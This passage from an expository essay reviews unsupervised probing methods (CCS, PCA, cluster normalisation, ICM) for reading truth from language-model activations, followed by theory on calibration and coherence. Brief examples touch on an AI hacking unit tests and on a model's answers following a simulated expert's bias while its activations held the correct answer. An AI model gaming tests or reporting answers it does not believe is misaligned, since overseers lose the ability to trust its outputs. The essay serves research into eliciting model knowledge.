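Both theorems concern probes in the abstract. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems do not show that training finds these arbitrary probes, or that a CCS probe can express them. A CCS probe's output is strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can approach zero but never reach it. More seriously, the probe relies on a weighted sum of the activations, which cannot express many functions of a sentence.

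A probe that detects whether a question mentions an animal gives the value 1 to both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", because both mention an animal. The values sum to 2 rather than 1, so the probe fails the consistency check badly. To get a low loss from the same feature, a probe would have to output 1 for animal questions ending in "yes" and for other questions ending in "no", and 0 for the rest. No weighted sum of an animal feature and a yes-or-no feature can do this, so the model itself must represent the combination of the two.

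This is quite plausible for some features. If a text states that Alice thinks the answer is "yes", the corresponding combination is whether the final word agrees with Alice. Representing agreement and disagreement would help a model predict what people write. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a probe that seems to detect Alice's opinion may only detect whether two words in the text are the same.

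The restriction to weighted sums is also weak when there is little data. If a layer of the model has more activations than the training set has sentences, a weighted sum can usually reproduce almost any pattern of coin flips on those sentences, though subtracting the averages rules out all heads or all tails. Such a fit is unlikely to carry over to new questions, because the activations contain no information about the coin.

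The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt wording and the training procedure. According to Farquhar and colleagues, there is no robust argument that any of these favours a probe that tracks truth, and in several of their experiments CCS found other features.

### Adding the other axioms

CCS tests only negation, so a natural response is to test more of the rules of probability. Hänni proposed searching for features that satisfy every rule of inference, such as the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q. The corresponding proposal for credences is to turn all the probability axioms into loss terms.

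Levinstein and Herrmann reply that checking all the axioms would rule out some properties but "will not come close to isolating truth". Compound sentences show why both parts of this are right. The axioms imply that "A and B" can never be more probable than B, because B covers every case in which A and B are both true, as well as any in which B is true without A. Suppose we give each sentence the value 1 if it mentions an animal and 0 otherwise:

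| Sentence | Mentions an animal | Computed from the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in France | 0 | 0 |
| Cats are mammals and Paris is in France | 1 | 0 |
| Cats are mammals or Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Cats are not mammals | 1 | 0 |

The middle column breaks the conjunction rule, because the sentence about both cats and Paris has a higher value than the sentence about Paris alone. It also breaks the negation rule. A search that included compound sentences would reject this function.

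The last column takes the same feature's values only for *atomic* sentences (those without "and", "or" or "not") and works out the rest by the usual truth tables. "A and B" gets 1 only if both parts do, "A or B" gets 1 if either part does, and "not A" gets the opposite value from A. If the atomic sentences are logically independent, there is a possible world in which the ones that mention animals are all true and the others are all false. The last column gives the truth values at that world, so it satisfies every probability axiom.

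Features that come in degrees can also be extended to coherent credence functions. Suppose a measure of how positive a sentence sounds assigns 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B. If we treat these numbers as the probabilities of independent events, "A and B" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and "A or B" gets 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. The resulting function is coherent because every world has a non-negative weight and the weights sum to one.

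Testing compound sentences is still useful in practice. A language model might well represent whether a sentence mentions an animal, but it is hard to see why it would combine the values of this feature by truth tables. The test requires the model to interpret compound sentences as intended. Hänni warns that the difference between "B, given A", "A and B" and "A implies B" is subtle in ordinary language, and suggests using selected sentences, such as ones about whether the height of a famous building lies between two numbers.

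Sentences about heights are also logically linked, which excludes more rivals. For example, ten sentences might state that a certain tower is more than 100 metres tall, more than 200 metres tall, and so on up to 1,000. Flipping a coin to label each sentence true or false can produce 1,024 patterns, but only 11 are consistent, one for each range in which the height could fall. The others contain a contradiction, such as the tower being taller than 300 metres but not taller than 200.

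A feature that has nothing to do with height will therefore usually fail this test. But all 11 consistent patterns pass, as does every weighted average of them, even though only one pattern gives the tower's actual height range. With twenty towers there are 11^20 consistent patterns, because the height of one tower places no logical limit on the height of another. We could exclude some of these patterns by adding the fact that one tower is taller than another, but that fact is a label, not a rule of logic.

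### Exchanging true and false

Reversing all of a function's values produces an extreme rival. If p gives A a credence of 0.7 and "not A" a credence of 0.3, the reversed function 1 − p gives them 0.3 and 0.7, which also sum to one, so the negation test cannot distinguish the two functions. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the accuracy of whichever function was more accurate on each test set. Choosing that function requires the correct answers, and the reported accuracy can never be below 50%.

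They also describe a way to choose the direction without labels. Suppose a probe puts two sentences in opposite groups. If the groups correspond to true and false, one sentence is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group containing the "and" sentence should then be the false one.

The conjunction rule provides the same test for credences. Suppose p gives 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.4 to "A and B", which by the axioms means that "A or B" gets 0.9:

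| Sentence | p | 1 − p | 1 − p with "and" and "or" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The function 1 − p is incoherent because it makes "A and B" more probable than A, and gives credence 0 to "A or not A", which is true in every world. But if we also swap the words "and" and "or", the resulting function is coherent. For example, if it gives A credence 0.3, B credence 0.4 and "A and B" credence 0.1, then it gives "A or B" credence 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, as additivity requires.

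The function in the last column is coherent even when "and" and the other logical words have their usual meanings, so knowing those meanings is not enough to exclude it. We get this function by reversing the credence in every atomic sentence and then working out the compounds correctly. Each possible world exchanges weights with its opposite, in which every atomic sentence has the other truth value. For example, the function's credence of 0.1 in "A and B" is p's credence that A and B are both false.

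The test of Burns and colleagues can identify the false group if a probe reverses compound sentences along with atomic ones. It gives the wrong result if the probe reverses only the atomic sentences and combines them correctly. If A is true and B is false, such a probe gives A the value 0, B the value 1 and "A and B" the value 0. The test then classifies the group with value 0 as false, although it contains A. A single label, such as one marking "2 + 2 = 4" as true, would reveal a reversal of all atomic sentences, but not one that leaves arithmetic sentences unchanged.

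### The beliefs of other people

The rivals described so far are mostly artificial and would be of little use to a model. It is harder to exclude functions that are coherent because someone worked to make them so, such as the beliefs of a careful thinker or the doctrine of a school of thought. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to be able to simulate the beliefs of other agents. They argue that features representing these beliefs will naturally satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge, so a method that tests for more of these properties could still find those features.

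A credence function can also be based on a consistent fiction. The Sherlock Holmes stories place Holmes in Baker Street but do not give his blood type, so they do not assign true or false to every proposition. A credence function can still represent them by dividing all its weight among the worlds in which everything in the stories is true. The resulting function is coherent and assigns credence 1 to the proposition that Holmes exists.

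Group opinion is a more complicated case. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might find the property "believed by most people". If everyone has a view on every question and there are no ties, most people believe exactly one of any proposition and its negation, so this property passes the negation test. But it can fail the conjunction rule, even if each person is perfectly consistent:

| | A | B | A and B |
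|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Believes | Believes | Believes |
| Second person | Believes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Third person | Rejects | Believes | Rejects |
| Most people | Believe | Believe | Reject |
| Share who believe it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A search that used all the axioms could reject majority opinion here, because a function that is certain of A and B must also be certain of "A and B". But the share of people who believe each proposition is coherent, because each person's beliefs match the truth values at some possible world and the share is an average of those truth values. This share tracks what people think, so where most people are wrong, it is higher for the falsehood than for the truth.

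These rivals can agree with the truth on nearly every question. A well-informed person is right about most things, so a function that matches her beliefs is too. The "human simulator" in the example of the diamond and the camera is one such function.

Searching only among features that a model has learned because they are useful, as Hänni suggested, does not exclude other people's beliefs either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and even different superstitions. Representing what astrologers believe about Mars, for example, helps the model predict the next sentence of a horoscope.

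## What unsupervised probes find in language models

Coherence doesn't distinguish the probes that track truth from the many that don't, but training without labels still returns a particular one. Farquhar and colleagues propose that training selects a probe that tracks the most salient feature. The *salience* of a feature is how strongly it shows in the activations, roughly the share of their variance that it accounts for. If they are right, a researcher can make a probe track something other than truth by making another feature more salient, without changing the questions. Researchers test this on questions with known answers. They withhold the answers during training, then use them to check what the probe has found.

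### The first results

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models far weaker than current ones. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with *zero-shot* answers, which they got by asking the model directly and taking the more probable reply. Because models often favour one reply whatever the question, Burns and colleagues also shifted the threshold so that each reply came up half the time.

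| Method | Average accuracy | Spread across prompt wordings (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, balanced | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Principal component analysis | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

These averages leave out one model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Among the other models, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa.

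Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the balanced zero-shot accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's output imitated the errors while the probe still picked out the true answers.

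A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when applied to the other datasets. Accuracy on reviews alone would not show that the probe detects truth, because a probe that detects whether the word "positive" fits a review's tone would give the same answers. But tone poorly explains the probe's accuracy on the other datasets, which include tasks about news topics and story endings.

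The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to salience. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations for each question, applied PCA to these differences, and classified each question by whether its difference was positive or negative along the resulting direction. Swapping the two halves of a pair reverses the sign of the difference along every direction, so every direction passes the negation test equally well, and only variance determines which one PCA finds. The method's accuracy was within about one point of CCS's.

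Farquhar and colleagues later compared the two methods question by question and found that they agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. The salience explanation predicts this, although some of the agreement could come from questions that are hard for any method.

### Why salient features get a low loss

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why two such different methods behave alike. Let X and Y be the readings of some feature from the "yes" and "no" halves of a pair. CCS subtracts the average of each group beforehand, so X and Y both average zero over the dataset. Writing E for an average over all pairs, the variance of their difference is

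Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which allows a probe to be confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which makes the probe's two values consistent. High variance in the differences is therefore associated with both confidence and consistency, which the CCS loss rewards.

Suppose one feature reads 2 and −2 on the halves of a pair, and a weaker one reads 0.5 and −0.5. A CCS probe maps readings to values between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, which gives:

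| Feature | Readings | p(yes), p(no) | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 2, −2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Weaker | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.143 |

Both features are perfectly consistent, and the probe could reach the same loss with the weaker one by multiplying its readings by four. So the loss does not rule out the weaker feature. But training usually starts from small weights and adjusts them gradually, and the stronger feature lowers the loss sooner.

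Laurito and colleagues show how a word that appears in both halves of a pair can mislead a probe, even though it should cancel out when the probe compares them. This can happen if the model also represents the combination of that word with the answer. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset end with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Along some direction, the "positive" half of a pair exceeds the "negative" half by 5 in the Banana prompts and by 1 in the Shed prompts. Subtracting the group averages removes the mean gap of 3, leaving +2 for every Banana prompt and −2 for every Shed prompt. A probe that uses this direction gets a low loss, but its answers depend only on the final word.

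### Distracting the probe

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and also tried PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method.

On ordinary prompts, all three methods were accurate. When a randomly chosen half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, with 100% accuracy, but others did not, so the starting values also mattered. Probes trained with labels continued to work, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

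This explanation risks being circular, since one could call whatever the probe finds "salient." Farquhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by plotting the activations. The plots show a prominent split between the two words and a fainter one between positive and negative reviews.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen view of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. Stating her view once was enough to produce a clear effect in Chinchilla and T5, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions.

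Such a probe might only detect matching words. This possibility matters for the claim that probes pick up the beliefs of simulated people, but not for the salience explanation, because neither Alice's view nor a match between words is the sentiment of the review.

In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer on texts about companies, as Alice would have done, and were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly identified the correct topic.

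Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this last result on three smaller models. None of their probes on Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, came close to always answering as Alice would. They suggest that the smaller model represents her attitude less clearly. In their plots, the activations split most prominently by which choice was correct, whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's dislike of capitalism.

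Mistral's own answers did follow Alice, and its zero-shot accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her attitude. PCA still identified the topic of those texts with 100% accuracy. This result is among the best evidence that an unsupervised method can recover a correct answer that the model does not give. It also fits the salience explanation, because the correct answer was the salient feature in this case.

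The last of these experiments added no rival feature and only changed the wording of the instructions. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked the questions plainly, with an instruction to take them literally and avoid myths, or with the same instruction addressed to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla the plain wording gave the lowest accuracy. Laurito and colleagues found results on TruthfulQA too variable to support a conclusion, and repeated the test on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements, with Mistral-7B:

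| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The probe trained on labels did equally well with every wording, so the wording apparently changed how prominent the truth was in the activations, not whether it was represented. The CCS loss does not indicate which wording to use.

Levinstein and Herrmann also reported in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features that are uncorrelated with truth.

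### Removing a distraction

If salient rivals cause the trouble, removing them before training may help. Laurito and colleagues average the activations of the two halves of each pair and sort these averages into clusters. They then subtract the "yes" and "no" averages computed within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset. In the numerical example above, the gap is 5 throughout the Banana cluster and 1 throughout the Shed cluster, so the subtraction leaves no trace of the word for a probe to detect.

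The method must not also remove truth. Every pair contains one true half and one false half, so their average should carry little information about which half is true, and the clusters should not separate true from false. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs further investigation.

With Mistral-7B and film reviews, the method gave these accuracies:

| Distraction | Probe | Usual subtraction | Subtraction by cluster | Probe trained with labels |
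|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random final word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random final word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement is large in three of the four cases. Alice's opinion affected the probes less here than in the Chinchilla experiments, and only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral tracked it.

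Clustering made almost no difference to the results for the three prompt wordings. Canavan and colleagues also found no appreciable benefit when they tried it on mathematics problems that came with a professor's opinion. The method assumes that features which divide the pairs into clusters are distractions. This is reasonable for many datasets, but it does not follow from coherence. Laurito and colleagues say that the method does not address the difference between what a model knows and what a character it simulates knows.

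### Internal Coherence Maximization

In 2025 Wen and colleagues reported much better results with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm that identified the gender of bloggers without labels. ICM does not train a probe on activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can infer each label from the others. For each example, the model takes all the other examples and their labels as input and assigns a probability to that example's label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The inconsistencies are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct. α, initially 50, sets the balance between mutual predictability and the inconsistencies.

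Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Of the 16 ways to label these claims, only four are consistent, meaning that exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true. The choice among those four depends on the concepts the model already has. Two of them combine honesty with hacking, or lying with correct code, and such labels would be hard to predict from one another for a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness. The other two are exact opposites, and what the model has learned about the word "harmless" leads it to select the one that favours honesty and correct code.

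Checking every set of labels is impossible for large datasets, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing inconsistencies as it goes. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong.

They used the resulting labels to train Llama 3.1 models from Meta and measured accuracy on separate test questions:

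| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |

Llama may have seen some of these questions during its original training, since GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the training data, but they point out that Llama's zero-shot accuracy without further training was only about 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. They also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

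The consistency rules contribute less to the algorithm's results than its name suggests. On TruthfulQA, removing them made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca they were essential, because without them the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to mutual predictability, and suggest that it may also enforce more complex consistency that simple rules miss.

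Wen and colleagues also tested labels that had the same accuracy as ICM's but random errors. Llama did substantially worse when it learned from these than from ICM's, and the researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of correctness better. If so, ICM should repeat the model's mistakes wherever that understanding is wrong.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and labeled that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. Always preferring the sun poem is consistent, but ICM did no better than random guessing. They explain that the concept was not "salient", meaning that the model doesn't associate the sun with a poem's quality. This sense of the word is broader than a share of variance in the activations, but it has the same role in the explanation. ICM returns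 whatever concept the model most readily associates with the prompt, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

### Harder data

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In these datasets truth is the most salient feature, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. Their 2026 experiments remove these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting a model, including bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next. They also tested a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

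The first set added a feature to GSM8K. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the added feature favoured one of them at random:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor said that this answer is right | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation in the solution | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Solution in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

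Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three. They infer its salience from the damage, so the result is weaker evidence for the salience explanation than Farquhar and colleagues' plots are. But it still shows that a rival feature has to be fairly prominent to do much damage.

The next test used two competing features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. The same was true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for ensembles built from PCA, which combine the scores of many probes.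 A model of this size may contain little information about whether such statements are true, which would make stance easier to find.

A similar test used comments from news sites, labeled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt was about explicitness, every unsupervised method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The methods seem to have found the same feature of the comments whichever question the prompt contained, so the failure was not specific to truth.

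The step that subtracts averages should cause trouble when the data are unbalanced. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "yes" half is true and every "no" half is false, so removing the average difference between the two groups should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in the final word. CCS and PCA did significantly worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. They should also have done worse when all the solutions were incorrect, but they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising, and it suggests that the simple account of what the subtraction removes is incomplete.

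The last challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variance in scores that came from variation among the GSM8K solutions. The share is 50% if both kinds of claim receive the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% if the political claims all score near the middle.

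No method without labels for this task reached 60%, even though some were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. In other words, their predictions were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. This is unsurprising for CCS, because its loss includes a confidence term. CCS also separated the examples partly by the dataset they came from. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing datasets in this way is unrealistic.

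The first of two attempted remedies was an ensemble of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. Each probe in turn joined the ensemble with a positive weight if it agreed with the current majority on more than half the examples, and with a negative weight otherwise. The hope is that at least one direction corresponds to truth, but voting does not favor that direction over the others.

The second remedy used labels from an easy task, comparing numbers, either to add a supervised term to the CCS loss or to give more weight to the probes in an ensemble that did well on that task. The labels supply outside information about which direction represents truth, as long as the same direction also works for the harder task. Both remedies helped with some of the added features, but neither was reliable across the tests.

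### When truth is the salient feature

Even if the salience explanation is right, unsupervised methods often work. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, and cited the success of PCA as evidence. Truth should be salient on ordinary datasets because the two halves of a contrast pair are almost identical text. Once the effect of "yes" and "no" is removed, the main remaining difference should be that one half is true.

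This defence is plausible, but it implies that the probe tracks truth because of how the data are designed and how the model represents them. A truth-tracking probe is equally coherent whether or not each prompt ends with "Banana" or "Shed". Adding those words changes which probe training finds, so coherence cannot explain why the original probe tracked truth.

The defender might then argue from experience that if truth has been the salient feature in most datasets with known answers, it may well be in the next one. This is ordinary induction, and its evidence is the labels from earlier datasets. How far it extends depends on whether the new questions resemble the old ones.

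A method that found a well-informed person's beliefs instead of the truth would do almost as well on film reviews and school mathematics. The blog posts are an exception, because ICM did much better than people on them, but Wen and colleagues could check its answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method that has picked out the wrong feature would fail without anyone noticing on questions that nobody can answer.

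## Calibration

A credence function is *calibrated* if its credences match frequencies, so that 80% of the propositions to which it gives 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other value it uses. Unlike coherence, calibration depends on which world is actual, so checking it requires truth labels. Calibration rules out many credence functions, but it does not single out those that track truth, because a forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can be calibrated.

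### Calibration and resolution

To see what calibration leaves out, sort the propositions into groups that share the same credence. Suppose a group has credence c and a share f of its propositions are true. Its average Brier score is f(1 − c)² + (1 − f)c², which equals (c − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over all groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

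- *Calibration error* is the average of (c − f)², the squared gap between a group's credence and its frequency of truths.
- *Resolution* is the average of (f − b)², where b is the share of truths among all the propositions. It is high when the groups separate truths from falsehoods.
- *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), which depends only on the facts and is the same for every credence function.

Take ten days, five of them rainy, so that uncertainty is 0.25. The table compares six ways of assigning credences to rain.

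| Credence in rain | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 on five days (four rainy), 0.2 on the rest (one rainy) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 on rainy days, 0 on dry days | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 on rainy days, 0.25 on dry days | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 on five days (four rainy), 0.8 on the rest (one rainy) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
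| 1 on four days (two rainy), 0 on the rest (three rainy) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The forecasters in the top three rows are all perfectly calibrated, though one knows nothing about individual days and another has perfect foresight. The fourth row adapts an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart 2022). This forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains on every day she gives a 0.75 chance of rain, but she separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly and has a better Brier score than two of the calibrated forecasters. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

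The last row shows a credence function based on an irrelevant feature, such as one that is certain of rain whenever the morning newspaper has an animal on its front page. It is right on five days out of ten. It is badly calibrated, because only half of its confident predictions of rain come true.

This rejection is easy to avoid. To *recalibrate* a credence function, we replace each credence with the frequency of truths in its group. Both groups in the newspaper example have a frequency of 0.5, so recalibration turns the function into a constant 0.5, which passes. Its Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.25, even though it carries no more information about the weather than before.

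Recalibration helps the forecaster in the fifth row much more. Her credences are the reverse of those in the second row, so changing her 0.2 to 0.8 and her 0.8 to 0.2 gives exactly the second row's credences. Reversing a function's values doesn't change its resolution, and we can tell from the labels which direction is correct, except for the newspaper function, which has no correct direction.

Recalibrating this way requires the outcomes of all ten days, which a forecaster has only afterwards. Foster and Hart prove that she can get the same benefit as she goes along by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days when she made that forecast. In the long run, this lowers her Brier score by at least her calibration error, even if an adversary chooses the weather. So anyone who keeps a record of outcomes can repair poor calibration, but the record will not improve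 useless sorting.

### Judging one's own calibration

If a forecaster without labels judges her calibration from her own credences, her verdict is known in advance. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather and then states her credence that it will rain the next day. An observer selects days for a test, such as those for which her credence in rain is about 30%. The observer can use any information the forecaster has when she makes the forecast, but not the weather on the day being forecast.

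Dawid proves that she must give credence 1 to the claim that if the test includes infinitely many days, the difference between the share of those days with rain and her average forecast for them will shrink to zero. This is because each day's error (the outcome, 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, minus her forecast) has an expected value of zero by her own credences, whatever happened before. She therefore expects the errors to cancel, as the gains and losses from a long series of fair bets would. The variance of each error is at most 1/4, so over 10,000 test days the standard deviation of the average error is at most 0.005.

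The theorem applies to every coherent forecaster who gets this feedback, however strange her beliefs. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is coherent and certain that she will be calibrated, but Kadane, given his own beliefs about the weather, expects her to be proved wrong within days.

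Dawid found his theorem troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Over many days, 80% of the maxima exceed her estimates. Most people would conclude that her estimates are too low and raise the next one. But if she is coherent, she must regard these results as independent tosses of a fair coin, so they give her no reason to expect the next maximum to exceed her estimate. She had already taken her past errors into account in making each estimate. If she now corrects for them again, she departs from her own prior, which Dawid counts as incoherent.

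He concluded that a forecaster should treat her prior as tentatively as a statistical model and replace it if it fails badly, even if that makes her incoherent. He admitted that the replacement might not do better. Kadane was less worried, because a complete prior already specifies how its owner would respond to every possible record, including this one, so she has no reason to change her mind afterwards. He also thought that no human could write down a complete prior, and pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite one.

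The theorem requires the feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider a person who learns none of the answers while judging a set of events that she regards as interchangeable. She expects to be calibrated only if she also regards the events as independent. Suppose she knows that a hundred sealed envelopes contain either all red cards or all blue cards, with equal chances. A credence of 0.5 that each card is red is reasonable, but it is certain to be miscalibrated, because the frequency of red will be 0 or 1. If she could open the envelopes one at a time, she would be certain of the colour after the first and right about the other ninety-nine.

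A forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still not be. Dawid had left open whether some coherent prior might be calibrated in every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. For any given prior, he describes weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast x: it is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30% and about 10% of the days with a forecast of 90%, an outcome to which the forecaster's prior gave a probability of zero.

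*The calibration question* (1984) proposes a different definition of calibration, which applies to a person's entire body of opinion instead of to limiting frequencies. It proves that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated in this sense, so this standard cannot help us choose between them.

### Calibration as a justification for coherence

In 1983, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used calibration for a different purpose. He tried to justify the probability axioms by appeal to frequencies, without mentioning bets. He proposed that a credence function should at least be *potentially* calibrated, meaning that its credences could match the frequencies in some possible collection of cases.

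De Finetti's theorem about weighted averages explains why this requirement leads to the axioms. The earlier example gave weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the four combinations of rain and wind. Picture ten days, of which one has rain and wind, two have rain only, three have wind only and four have neither. It rains on three of these days, so the frequency of rain is 0.3, the same as the credence. The match holds for every other proposition about rain and wind as well. In the other direction, frequencies are averages of truth values, so any function that matches them is coherent. (If some weights are not fractions, no finite collection matches exactly, but longer collections can come as close as we like.)

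This argument for coherence has some appeal because it connects credences to the world rather than to bets with a bookmaker. But it does not narrow the choice among coherent functions, because all of them are potentially calibrated. Narrowing the choice would require actual calibration, which the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 is a poor standard for judging credences in both the long run and the short run.

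His objection about the long run draws on Dawid's theorem. If every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is certain she will eventually be calibrated, the prospect of long-run calibration gives none of them a reason to prefer another's opinions to her own.

Seidenfeld observed that scoring people by calibration in the short run encourages them to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster knows that exactly five of the next ten days will be rainy, and has evidence that makes her 90% confident of rain on five particular days and 10% confident on the others. She is sure to be perfectly calibrated if she announces 0.5 every day, but cannot be if she announces her real credences, because the frequency of rain over five days can be 0.8 or 1 but never 0.9. The calibration score is therefore not proper, since she can improve her score by ignoring her evidence. The full Brier score removes this incentive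 by also rewarding resolution.

### Calibration without knowledge

The constant forecaster in these examples needs to know how often it rains. But a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing this, whatever the weather turns out to be.

A forecaster cannot guarantee calibration with a fixed rule that determines each forecast from the past. An opponent who knew the rule could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that it always rained after low forecasts and never after high ones. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that she can succeed if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. This holds even if the opponent knows her method and the whole history of the weather, as long as the opponent doesn't know the result of the day's random draw.

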